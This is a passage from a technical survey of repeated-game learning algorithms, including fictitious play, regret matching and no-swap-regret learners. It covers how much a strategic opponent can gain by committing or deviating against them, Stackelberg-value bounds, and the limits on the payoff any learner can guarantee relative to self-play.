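| 1 | Left | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Right | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | Left | 0.33 | −0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | Left | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 |

After Column has played Right once, it plays Left with probability 1, because its regret for Left after T rounds is 1/T, which is positive, and its regret for Right stays negative. The published proof concludes only that this probability tends to 1. Row earns 5(c + 1) in every round but one, compared with 5 in self-play, so the rationality ratio is again c + 1.

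The same game is also a counterexample for fictitious play, so one game would have been enough for both theorems. When both players use fictitious play, they also settle on Down and Right. When Row always plays Up, a Column player using fictitious play also responds with Left.

Column does lose in this game, where its payoff falls from 5 to 2, a learner-side ratio of 0.4. The ratio can be made arbitrarily small by raising Column's payoff at Down and Right. If that payoff were 500 instead of 5, self-play would still settle there and Column would still answer Up with Left, so its payoff would fall from 500 to 2. Regret matching therefore does not guarantee a learner any fixed fraction of its self-play payoff.

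None of this contradicts the no-regret guarantee, which ensures only that Column gets at least its security value. In the original game that value is 1.8, which Column can secure by playing Left with probability 4/5. With regret matching, Column gets slightly more, 2.

### Committing to a dominated action

In both games, the deviator keeps playing a strictly dominated action, so another action would earn it more in each round whatever the learner does in that round. The deviator gains only because its repeated play eventually changes the learner's reply. A learner that uses only its own payoffs and the other player's past actions cannot detect that the action is dominated, so it adjusts its play to exploit the repetition.

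Commitment can cause a large initial loss if the deviator starts late. Suppose the players of the first game have spent 100 rounds at Up and Left when Column switches to Right. Row keeps playing Up until Right outnumbers Left by more than two to one, which takes about 200 rounds. During those rounds Column earns 2 per round instead of 10, losing about 1,600 in total. With c = 9, it then gains 90 per round and recovers the loss in 18 rounds. A deviation that begins after a million rounds takes two million more to work. An impatient player might not accept that delay, but it does not affect the long-run payoff.

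Schipper shows that Rowena can use this trick of playing one game as if it were another in almost every two-player game with a pure equilibrium. It earns her at least her Stackelberg value for pure strategies, which is what she would get by fixing the action that is best for her once Colin has replied to it.

She can sometimes get much more by mixing actions. Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, give this example, in which Row is the deviator and Column uses fictitious play:

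| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| Down | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

If self-play reaches the pure equilibrium, Up and Left, Row gets 6. If Row always plays Down, Column settles on Right and Row gets 7. Row would get 15 from Down against Middle, but when Column is certain that Row will play Down, it prefers Right, which gives it 9, to Middle, which gives it 8.

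A little of Up removes that preference. If Row plays Up in one round out of six, Middle and Right both promise Column 7.83. Assuming that Column breaks the tie in Row's favour, Row then earns

(1/6) × 10 + (5/6) × 15 = 14.17

per round. Without that assumption, Row can play Up slightly more often and get almost as much. Column stays on Middle as long as Up makes up between one sixth and seven tenths of Row's past actions.

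The order of Row's actions matters as well as their proportions, because Column responds to the running frequencies. If Row repeats one Up followed by five Downs, the share of Up never falls below one sixth. If Row starts each cycle with the Downs instead, the share does fall below one sixth, and Column switches to Right for part of the time. In a three-player example from Vundurthy and colleagues, a deviator earns 5.78 per round with one sequence and 3.67 with another that uses the same three actions in the same proportions but in a different order. That player earns 3 in self-play.

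In the two-player example, the learner, Column, gets 10 at the pure equilibrium, 7.83 under Row's mixed commitment, and 9 if Row always plays Down. The ratios of Column's payoff under deviation to its equilibrium payoff are therefore 0.78 and 0.9. The mixed commitment is more profitable for Row than always playing Down and worse for Column, though Column's loss is modest.

These ratios depend on which of the game's three equilibria self-play reaches. In simulations by Bajaj and colleagues, the players tried every cell once and then used fictitious play, which led to a mixed equilibrium with payoffs of 8.33 for Row and 7.83 for Column. Relative to that equilibrium, the same deviation multiplies Row's payoff by 1.7 instead of 2.36, and Column loses nothing. The rationality ratio of fictitious play in a given game is therefore well defined only for a specified opening.

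Even when a game has a unique equilibrium, the equilibrium payoff may differ from what fictitious play earns against itself, because fictitious play does not always converge. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) identifies games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium in which two fictitious players earn more on average than they would at equilibrium. In such games, using the equilibrium payoff as the denominator would overstate the gain from deviating. The two unboundedness theorems avoid both problems because play in their games reaches the same equilibrium from any opening.

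### Predicting the learner's next action

A fictitious player that faces a constant action eventually plays the best reply to it, which yields at least the security value. The player can do much worse against an opponent that keeps changing its action. This can happen in a version of matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails. The learner receives 1 if the choices match and a small positive amount e if they differ, and the opponent receives e if they match and 1 if they differ.

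The learner can guarantee itself (1 + e)/2 per round by tossing a fair coin. In self-play, fictitious play also gives each player (1 + e)/2 per round in the long run.

Fictitious play chooses whichever side the opponent has played more often. Suppose it chooses heads when the counts are equal. An opponent that knows this can work out the learner's next choice and play the other side:

| Round | Opponent's past heads and tails | Learner | Opponent | Learner's payoff |
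|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | tails | e |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | heads | e |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | heads | tails | e |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | heads | e |

The pattern repeats forever, and the learner never matches. With e = 0.01, it earns 0.01 per round, although its security value and its self-play payoff are both 0.505. The learner-side ratio is 0.02, and it tends to 0 as e does. The opponent's payoff rises from 0.505 to 1, so its rationality ratio is only 1.98, and no deviation in this game could raise it above 2. In the first game, the deviator's gain is unlimited and the learner profits, so the two games together give a strong reason to report both ratios.

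The opponent needs to know the learner's algorithm, payoffs and tie-breaking rule. Breaking ties at random only partly protects the learner. The counts are equal in every second round, and in those rounds the learner matches half the time, but the opponent can still predict its choice in the other rounds. The learner's average payoff is about 0.26, roughly half its security value.

Vundurthy and colleagues study a version of fictitious play in which the learner sees the opponent's current action before replying. This particular attack fails against that version because the opponent's action changes the counts before the learner moves. In the simultaneous version, the opponent earns almost twice the 0.505 it could get by committing to any fixed strategy, while the learner switches actions every round.

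*Conditional Universal Consistency* points out that an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule, not just fictitious play, by predicting the rule's next action and choosing the response that minimises the learner's payoff. More memory or a better forecast does not help if the opponent can run the same calculation.

### Why randomising helps

Regret matching can withstand this opponent because it chooses its action at random when both regrets are positive. The opponent may know the probabilities, but it must move before seeing which action was chosen.

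The protection is easy to verify in matching pennies. Let h and t be the learner's positive total regrets for heads and tails, so that it plays heads with probability h/(h + t). Suppose the opponent plays tails. If the learner has drawn heads, it fails to match and t rises by 1 − e. If it has drawn tails, it matches and h falls by 1 − e. The expected change in h² + t² is

2(1 − e) × [t × h/(h + t) − h × t/(h + t)] + (1 − e)².

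The two terms in the square brackets cancel, which leaves (1 − e)², which is below 1. The same happens if the opponent plays heads. The expected sum of squares therefore grows by less than 1 per round, and after T rounds a typical total regret is at most about √T. Dividing by T gives an average regret of at most about 1/√T, or 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. The learner's average payoff is therefore either above 0.505 or within about that distance of it, whatever the opponent knows.

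Regret matching is still predictable in some rounds. If only the regret for tails is positive, the learner plays tails for certain, and the opponent can play heads. Each such mismatch raises the learner's total regret for heads by 1 − e, and the learner's choice becomes random again once that total is positive. This can take several rounds if the total is far below zero. But the total falls only when the learner plays tails and matches, so a long run of predictable mismatches can occur only after about as many rounds in which the learner matched.

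Fictitious play can be repaired in a similar way. *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play* makes the probability of each action an exponential function of what that action would earn against the opponent's past frequencies. When heads and tails look almost equally good, the learner chooses each about half the time, whereas plain fictitious play picks whichever is slightly ahead. This rule guarantees the learner nearly its security value against any opponent. Plain fictitious play has the same guarantee if it switches actions infrequently, but the opponent in matching pennies wins by making it switch constantly.

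However, randomising does not stop an opponent from gaining by commitment. The smoothed rule and regret matching are both meant to respond to an opponent that always does the same thing, and Row used that response to gain against regret matching in the second game.

### The reach of the counterexamples

The theorems show that no single number bounds the gain from deviating across all games. The game changes with c, and within each game the range of payoffs still limits the ratio.

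A counterexample also does not show how often such games arise. These two do not depend on exact ties, because their proofs use only strict inequalities, so a slight change in any payoff leaves the ratio above c. Schipper proves a broader result for algorithms that ignore the other player's payoffs and converge to equilibrium. Against such an algorithm, a strategic teacher earns strictly more on average than a player who learns in the same way as the opponent. The average is over all two-player games with a pure equilibrium, with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The teacher therefore earns more in a positive share of these games, but the theorem does not give the size of that share or of the teacher's typical gain.

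Schipper also identifies two classes of games in which a player gains nothing by teaching an opponent that uses a suitable algorithm. In the first, eliminating each player's dominated actions once solves the game, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second consists of common-interest games, in which one pair of payoffs is best for both players.

Fictitious play fails even with the second exception. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each earns 100 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0.5 if their choices differ. If both use fictitious play and open with B, they keep choosing B because each expects the other to do so. If one player instead always chooses A, the other switches to A in round 2, and the first player earns 100 per round from then on instead of 1. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make the ratio between these payoffs arbitrarily large, even though the players'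 interests don't conflict.

Measuring the typical gain from deviating requires samples of games, and the proofs come with very little such evidence. In three games that Bajaj and colleagues took from a standard generator of test games, deviating from fictitious play multiplied the deviator's payoff by 1.09, 1.24 and 3.9.

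## Theorems on what a strategic opponent gains from a no-regret learner

The deviators in the two games of the previous section committed to one action and waited for the learner to adapt. The Stackelberg value measures how much such a commitment is worth. For Row, it is the most Row can earn in a single round by announcing a mixed strategy x and letting Column choose a best reply b:

V_Row = max over x, and over best replies b to x, of R_Row(x, b).

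If Column has several best replies, the definition uses the one that gives Row the highest payoff. V is never below Row's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because Row could announce its equilibrium strategy. In the three-action game of Vundurthy and colleagues, V is 14.17, the payoff Row earned by playing Up with probability 1/6.

### What every no-regret learner concedes

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value V against any no-regret learner. The opponent needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

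In the proof, the opponent gives up a little payoff to make the intended reply strictly best. In that game, Row can break Column's tie between Middle and Right by raising the probability of Up from 1/6 to 1/5. Middle then earns Column 7.8 per round, Right 7.6 and Left 2.8. In expectation, each round of Right adds 0.2 to Column's total regret, and each round of Left adds 5. If Column's algorithm keeps its total regret below 100 over 10,000 rounds, it can play Right in at most 500 of them, so Row averages at least 13.66, compared with 14 if Column always played Middle. In longer games, this gap shrinks toward zero along with Column's regret per round.

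The theorem assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy always matches or beats. Without that assumption, the opponent may be unable to make the intended reply strictly best. The theorem also covers only one learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the third player earns less than its Stackelberg value. The third player can still guarantee itself a "correlated Stackelberg value", which assumes that the learners respond to its announced strategy with a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

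### Mean-based learners

Some no-regret learners concede more than V. Many of these are mean-based, meaning they almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. In a game of T rounds, a learner is γ-mean-based if, whenever an action's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, it plays that action with probability at most γ. A mean-based learner is γ-mean-based for some γ that tends to zero as T grows.

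Fictitious play meets the mean-based condition with γ = 0, although it is not a no-regret learner. Multiplicative weights is both mean-based and no-regret. It plays each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of the action's total payoff, much like the smoothed fictitious play of the previous section. EXP3 adapts multiplicative weights to players who see only the payoff of the action they took.

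A mean-based learner weights all past rounds equally, so an opponent can make an action attractive early and exploit that record later. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a seller who offers one item per round to a learning buyer. The buyer values the item at 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, and learns separately for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round.

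The seller instead accepts only two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 always gets the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half.

| Buyer's value | Gain per round from bidding 1, first half | Loss per round, second half | Buyer stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | after round 2T/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | at round T |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

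When its value is 1/2, the buyer overpays throughout the second half, because the credit from the free items lasts until the end. The seller collects 1 in every round between T/2 and 2T/3, and in half the rounds after that. Its total revenue is T/6 + T/6 = T/3, a third more than it would earn from a fixed price.

The buyer ends with a surplus of T/8, which is half of what it would keep at a fixed price of 1/4 and the same as it would keep at a fixed price of 1/2. Both fixed prices earn the seller the same revenue. Braverman and colleagues prove that by adding more bids, each with its own cheap and expensive periods, the seller can take almost the full value of the item, T/2 in the example, and leave the buyer with almost nothing. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers.

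Full extraction requires a buyer willing to bid above its value. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still beat the best fixed price by lowering its minimum price over time, which earns 7T/24 in the example. For some distributions of values, the revenue from this strategy exceeds the best fixed-price revenue by an arbitrarily large factor.

The same trick works without private values. Deng and colleagues construct the following game, shown here with constants added to keep payoffs positive and one small parameter set to 0.1. Row is the opponent and Column is the learner.

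| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2.1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 5, 2 |

Row would like to play Bottom against Right for a payoff of 5. But if Row announces that it will play Bottom with probability above one half, Column prefers Middle. At exactly one half, Column is willing to play Right, and Row averages 3. No other announcement does better, so V = 3.

Row can do better by playing Top for half the game and Bottom for the other half. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always picks the action with the highest total responds as follows, if it breaks the opening tie in favour of Left:

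| Rounds | Row | Column | Row's payoff per round | Column's totals at the end: Left, Middle, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 3 | 1,050; 500; 1,000 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 3 | 1,100; 650; 1,100 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 5 | 1,550; 2,000; 2,000 |

Row averages 3.9. Middle is the best reply throughout the second half, but Column avoids it until the game ends because it did poorly in the first half. Column earns 2,000 in total, as much as the best fixed action would have earned, so its external regret is zero.

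Row's gain here depends on when the game ends. From round 1,001, Column would play Middle if Row continued with Bottom, and Row would earn 1 per round. To bring Column back to Left, Row would have to play Top for 4,500 rounds, also earning 1 per round. Row's average is always 3 or less by the time Column returns, and it also sinks to 3 or less if Row never brings Column back. So no strategy against fictitious play gives Row a long-run payoff above V in this game. If the learner wiped its memory every 1,000 rounds, Row could repeat the scheme and earn an average of 3.9 per round forever.

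### Swap regret

In each of the 450 rounds in which Column played Right, Row played Bottom, and Middle would have earned Column 3 instead of 2. External regret misses this because Middle did badly in the first half. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action:

swap regret = max over π of (1/T) × (sum over rounds t of [R(a_t, π(b_t)) − R(a_t, b_t)]).

Here R is the learner's payoff, a_t and b_t are the opponent's and the learner's actions in round t, and π maps each of the learner's actions to a replacement, possibly the same action. In the example, replacing Right with Middle and keeping Left would have gained Column 450 over 1,000 rounds, so its swap regret is 0.45. A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret tends to zero against every opponent. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner from any no-regret algorithm.

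Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent cannot average more than V in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner, where V is the most the opponent can earn from any mixed strategy paired with a best reply to it. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be nearly a best reply to the opponent's average play in the group, because otherwise replacing it would have improved the learner's payoff. The opponent therefore averages at most about V in each group, and so overall.

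Researchers call a learner with this cap "strategically robust". Ordinary no-regret learning is enough in two cases. In constant-sum games, a no-regret learner gets at least its equilibrium payoff, so the opponent gets at most V. If the learner has only two actions, Left and Right, replacing every Left with Right gives the same total as always playing Right, so a learner with no external regret also has no swap regret.

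For games in general, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that low swap regret is also necessary. They take any sequence of payoffs on which a learner has total swap regret R and build a game in which the opponent can reproduce that sequence, one action per round. The opponent's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from the best rule for replacing its actions, so playing the sequence in order earns the opponent R/2 in total. Announcing a fixed strategy earns it nothing, because a learner that best-replies cannot gain by replacing its action. The opponent therefore beats the Stackelberg value by at least R/2.

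When the learner's payoffs depend on a type that only it observes in each round, like the buyer's value in the auction, the opponent can sometimes get more than V even if the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type. Mansour and colleagues define a stronger condition, polytope swap regret, that limits the opponent to V. The known algorithms for meeting it take time exponential in the number of types.

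Braverman and colleagues had already found a simpler remedy for their auction. Their modified buyer also has no regret relative to bidding as it would with a lower value. In the example, the original buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to copy its own behaviour at 1/4 and stop bidding after round 2T/3. The seller can earn no more from the modified buyer than by setting the best fixed price.

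### Leaving a pair of no-swap-regret learners

If both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. A player who switches to another algorithm can earn up to its Stackelberg value. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* uses this comparison to determine when a pair of no-swap-regret algorithms is stable, meaning that neither player gains by switching. Some pair is stable if and only if the game has a correlated equilibrium that gives both players their Stackelberg values. Every pair is stable if and only if every correlated equilibrium does so. Both conditions can be checked in polynomial time. The result assumes that every action is either the unique best reply to some strategy or never a best reply.

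Many games fail the test. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player gains by leaving, whichever no-swap-regret algorithms the players use. "Almost every" means that adding small random amounts to all the payoffs of any game produces an exception with probability zero. Here is a small case:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 3 | 6, 1 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

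The only correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which Row plays Up with probability 1/3 and Column plays Left with probability 5/6. Row earns 1.83 and Column 1.67. If Row deviates and plays Up slightly less than a third of the time, Column's best reply is always to play Right. Row's payoff then rises to almost 2.67, about 1.45 times its equilibrium payoff, while Column still earns about 1.67.

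Zero-sum games are the important exception. They often lack a pure equilibrium, but neither player gains by deviating, because the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium payoff. In other games, even a pure equilibrium does not guarantee stability, as the next example shows.

### From a cap to a ratio

All these theorems compare the deviator's payoff with V, while the rationality ratio compares it with the self-play payoff. For a no-swap-regret algorithm A in a game that satisfies the assumption above, the two are linked by

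sup over A′ of s(A′, A) = V_i / U_i(A, A).

For other no-regret algorithms, the right-hand side is a lower bound. Strategic robustness therefore limits the numerator to V but does not determine how small the denominator is.

Suppose a firm (Row) chooses its product's quality each round, and a customer (Column) decides whether to buy before learning the quality. K is any number above 1.

| | Buy | Don't buy |
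|---|---|---|
| High quality | K, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| Low quality | K + 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Low quality is the firm's dominant action, so a no-regret firm almost always chooses it, and the customer learns not to buy. Any two no-regret learners therefore get long-run payoffs of 1 for the firm and 2 for the customer.

If the firm instead commits to high quality, a no-regret customer learns to buy, and the firm earns K. The firm can do slightly better by supplying high quality just over half the time, since buying still gives the customer a little more than 2. The firm's Stackelberg value is K + 0.5. With K = 100, deviating multiplies the firm's payoff by up to 100.5, even though it can never average more than V against a no-swap-regret customer.

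Since K can be any number, no algorithm that is no-regret against every opponent can be c-rational for any constant c. Bajaj and colleagues proved this for regret matching, and the firm's game extends the result to every such algorithm. To keep the ratio bounded in this game, an algorithm would have to incur regret against some firms by not rewarding reliably good products, because any such reward gives the firm a reason to abandon the prescribed algorithm.

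The customer loses nothing by being so responsive. It can guarantee itself 2 by never buying, so a no-regret customer has a learner-side ratio of at least 1 in this game, whatever the firm does. Strategic robustness does not ensure such a ratio in other games. Regret matching is strategically robust in one game from the previous section because it has only two actions there, yet the opponent's commitment cuts its payoff from 500 in self-play to 2, a loss of 99.6 per cent.

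A learner can fail to be strategically robust and still have a modest ratio of deviation payoff to self-play payoff. In Deng and colleagues' game, self-play can settle at Top and Left, where Row earns 3. In that case, the scheme that earns Row more than V over 1,000 rounds raises Row's payoff by a factor of only 1.3.

### When the cap protects nothing

The Stackelberg value assumes that the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. An opponent that does not know them may be able to infer them from how the learner adapts. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies a buyer whose private value stays the same throughout the game. Suppose this value is either 4 or 10, and the seller believes it is 10 with probability 30 per cent. In a single sale, a price of 4 earns the seller 4 for certain, while a price of 10 earns 3 on average. The seller would choose 4, which leaves a buyer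 with a value of 10 a surplus of 6.

In the repeated game, the seller can first charge 7. A no-regret buyer learns to buy at that price if its value is 10 and to refuse if its value is 4. Once the buyer's behaviour has revealed its value, the seller charges just under that value for the rest of the game. Okumura proves that this kind of test works against every no-regret algorithm, for any finite number of possible values, and leaves the buyer with almost no surplus.

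No-swap-regret algorithms are no safer, because they are no-regret algorithms too. If the seller knows that the buyer values the item at 10, the Stackelberg value is also 10, so a seller who takes the full 10 stays within the cap. Some standard algorithms outside the no-regret class do even worse. If a buyer tries each option and then commits to the best one, the seller can raise the price after the trial period, even above the buyer's value. These failures come from particular learning rules, but Okumura constructs another rule that preserves some of the buyer's surplus.

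The learner can also be uncertain about its opponent's payoffs. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) ask which algorithm a learner should choose if it knows only the probability of each possible opponent, and the opponent will respond optimally. They describe an algorithm by its "menu", the set of average outcomes an opponent can bring about against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. A learner can therefore start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes it wants certain opponents to choose.

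Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for constructing the no-regret algorithm that maximises the learner's payoff. Without the no-regret requirement, their method is efficient only if the game or the number of possible opponents is small, and one of its key steps is NP-hard in general. An algorithm chosen to maximise the learner's payoff can still leave the opponent with a large gain from deviating.

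### How hard the best exploitation is to find

An opponent that knows both payoff tables can compute its Stackelberg strategy in polynomial time by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions. If it does not know the learner's payoffs, it has to find the learner's best replies by experiment, which is slow against a mean-based learner. To see such a learner's reply to a new action, the opponent must first outweigh the entire history of play, so each test multiplies the length of the game by a constant factor. If each test doubled the history, 20 tests would take about a million rounds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* constructs games in which an opponent needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to approach its Stackelberg value against a certain mean-based learner. A polynomial number is enough against any no-swap-regret learner, even though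 these learners best resist manipulation.

In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) avoid large swings in the history by aiming for an approximate local optimum, a strategy that no small change would improve much. Under assumptions that exclude badly degenerate games, their method needs a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. They prove that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. A local optimum can be worth much less than V, although its value equals V in security games, where a defender allocates guards among targets.

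Finding the opponent's best sequence of actions is harder than finding V, even with full knowledge of the game and the learner. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best. The result applies to every deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, even if the opponent can mix its actions in every round.

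*Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) shows that computing an opponent's best payoff against a learner becomes hard just beyond zero-sum games. In a rank-one game, the sum of the two payoff tables is a matrix of rank one, so each entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Nash equilibria of these games are easy to compute. But against a learner that follows replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, it is NP-hard to estimate the opponent's best total payoff even to within 1/10. The problem stays hard if the opponent must use the same mixed strategy throughout.

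Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that in a zero-sum game, the opponent of a no-regret learner can do nearly as well as possible by best-replying to the learner's current mixed strategy in each round. This earns at least the value of the game each round, and the learner's regret bound prevents any sequence of actions from earning much more on average.

Fictitious play has no such bound. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the opponent's best sequence of actions against it is NP-hard even in zero-sum games, and so is guaranteeing any constant fraction of the best payoff. The paper calls the opponent's gain over the Stackelberg strategy the "deception bonus". This bonus is zero if the learner has a dominant action, but in other games it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

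Some of these gains take a very long time to obtain. In one of Ahmadi and colleagues' games, the opponent's only reward is one it can collect once, when the learner plays a particular action. The learner plays that action only after the opponent has played its own actions in exact proportions set by a list of prime numbers. This preparation takes 247 rounds with the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, and about 9.9 billion with the first ten primes.

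Hardness of this kind gives a learner little security, because it concerns the worst games in a large class and the last part of the opponent's possible gain. In the firm's game, the opponent can multiply its payoff by 100 just by supplying good products.

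## Limits that apply to every learning algorithm

In any two-player game, an opponent can hold any learner to its security value. In the regret-matching game with a payoff of 500, the learner's payoff fell from 500 per round in self-play to 2 when its opponent committed to a dominated action. The learner's security value in that game is 1.998, so a better algorithm would not have helped much.

### The bound

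Let v be the learner's security value and u its self-play payoff, U_i(A, A). Suppose the opponent works out its minimax strategy and draws an action from it in every round, whatever has happened before. Each of the learner's actions then has an expected payoff of at most v, so no algorithm can average more than v. It follows that

inf over A′ of U_i(A, A′) / U_i(A, A) ≤ v / u.

The opponent needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm. More memory, more computing power or advance knowledge of the opponent's plan would not help the learner.

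No-regret learners, such as those in Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, attain this bound because they earn at least v against any opponent. Their learner-side ratio is therefore exactly v/u for any u.

For other algorithms, the ratio is the product of v/u and the share of v that the algorithm guarantees:

| Algorithm and game | Lowest payoff ÷ v | v ÷ u | Learner-side ratio |
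|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always cooperate, Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Fictitious play, matching pennies | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Regret matching, game with the 500 payoff | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Fictitious play does badly in matching pennies because it is predictable, and a better design can fix that. Regret matching already guarantees all of v, so its ratio in the last game can rise only if it earns less in self-play.

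### How small the bound can get

In one form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and d from mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets d/2. The security value is d, so an algorithm that cooperates with itself has a learner-side ratio of at most d/3. If d is 0.03, an opponent can take away 99 per cent of the learner's self-play payoff.

The players' interests do not have to conflict. In this coordination game they always receive the same payoff:

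| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row can guarantee 10/11 by playing A with probability 1/11, and Column can hold Row to that amount by doing the same. An algorithm that settles on A in self-play earns 10, so its learner-side ratio is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the larger prize is K instead of 10, the security value is K/(K + 1) and the bound is 1/(K + 1). Replacing the zeros with a tiny positive number, to keep all payoffs positive, barely changes these results.

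Equal prizes can produce the same problem. If each player has 100 actions and both earn 1 when their actions match and 0 otherwise, the security value is 1/100. An algorithm that learns to match its copy earns 1, so an opponent can cut its payoff by 99 per cent by choosing uniformly at random.

Suppose an algorithm guaranteed its user a fixed fraction α of its self-play payoff in every game. Its self-play payoff could then never exceed v/α. In the coordination game v is always below 1, so with α = 1/2 the algorithm would earn less than 2 against itself even if the larger prize were a million. An algorithm that does well against itself in all such games therefore cannot guarantee a fixed fraction of its self-play payoff across them.

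This limit can apply even to an algorithm that aims only for a Nash equilibrium. In the game with the 500 payoff, the only equilibrium is the outcome that pays the learner 500. Both v/u and the ratio it bounds depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale.

### A perfect ratio from a poor self-play payoff

A learner can easily get a learner-side ratio of 1 by giving up the gains from self-play. In the coordination game, a player that chooses A with probability 1/11 in every round earns 10/11 against every opponent, including its own copy. Its ratio is therefore 1, but two such players earn less than a tenth of what they could.

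No-regret learners can also end up earning only their security value. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two such learners end up defecting and earn 0.2 each, which is their security value. Their ratio of payoff under deviation to payoff against themselves is therefore 1. Two players using tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, earn 0.6 each, so tit-for-tat has a ratio of at most 1/3.

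An algorithm could score well while earning an even lower payoff. Two copies could recognise each other by an agreed opening sequence and then deliberately miscoordinate. The algorithm's ratio would still be 1 as long as no opponent could push its payoff below what the copies earn against each other.

A security condition must therefore be paired with a lower bound on the self-play payoff. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* separately requires a payoff of at least the security value against general opponents and a payoff close to the optimum in self-play.

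An algorithm that earns at least a floor of F in self-play can keep a fraction α of its self-play payoff under deviation only if αF ≤ v. In the coordination game, α can be at most 0.09 with a floor of 10, and at most 0.91 with a floor of 1, the payoff at the worse of the two pure equilibria.

### What a deviator can always earn

Security values also constrain the rationality ratio. A deviator can ignore its opponent's behaviour and draw every action from its own safest strategy, which earns it at least v. An algorithm can therefore be c-rational only if

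u ≥ v / c

for both players in every game.

Fictitious play can violate this condition without any teaching by the deviator. In the earlier game, two players using fictitious play with the same expectations keep choosing the same action as each other, although they are paid only for choosing different ones. If a match pays 0.01 instead of nothing and a mismatch pays 1, each earns 0.01 per round. A player who switches to tossing a fair coin earns 0.505 on average, about 50 times as much.

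The condition is necessary but not sufficient. No-regret learners always earn at least v in self-play, yet the firm in the previous section could earn 100 times as much by deviating from a no-regret algorithm. Under perfect monitoring, algorithms that detect and punish deviation can remove the gain from deviating.

Taken together, the two bounds confine the self-play payoff of a c-rational algorithm that also guarantees its user a fraction α:

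v / c ≤ u ≤ v / α.

If the ratios c and α are both 1 in every game, each player must earn exactly its security value in self-play. The strategy of always defecting does this in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer who wants the gains from cooperation can still require c = 1 but must accept an α below 1.

### Weaker demands

One option is to restrict the games. In a constant-sum game, two no-regret learners each earn exactly v, so they can have a ratio of 1 without giving up any payoff. Tennenholtz's two-line message game is also favourable, since each sender can guarantee about 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff when there are many senders. Common-interest games, in which the players always receive equal payoffs, help with only one of the two ratios. If an algorithm finds the best outcome, nobody can gain by deviating from it. But the coordination game above is also a common-interest game, and its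 learner-side bound can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Another option is to consider only self-interested deviators, who would not accept less than their self-play payoff. In the coordination game, the learner also earns 10 against any opponent that still earns 10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this restriction raises grim trigger's ratio from 1/3 to 1, because an opponent can average 3 against it only by cooperating.

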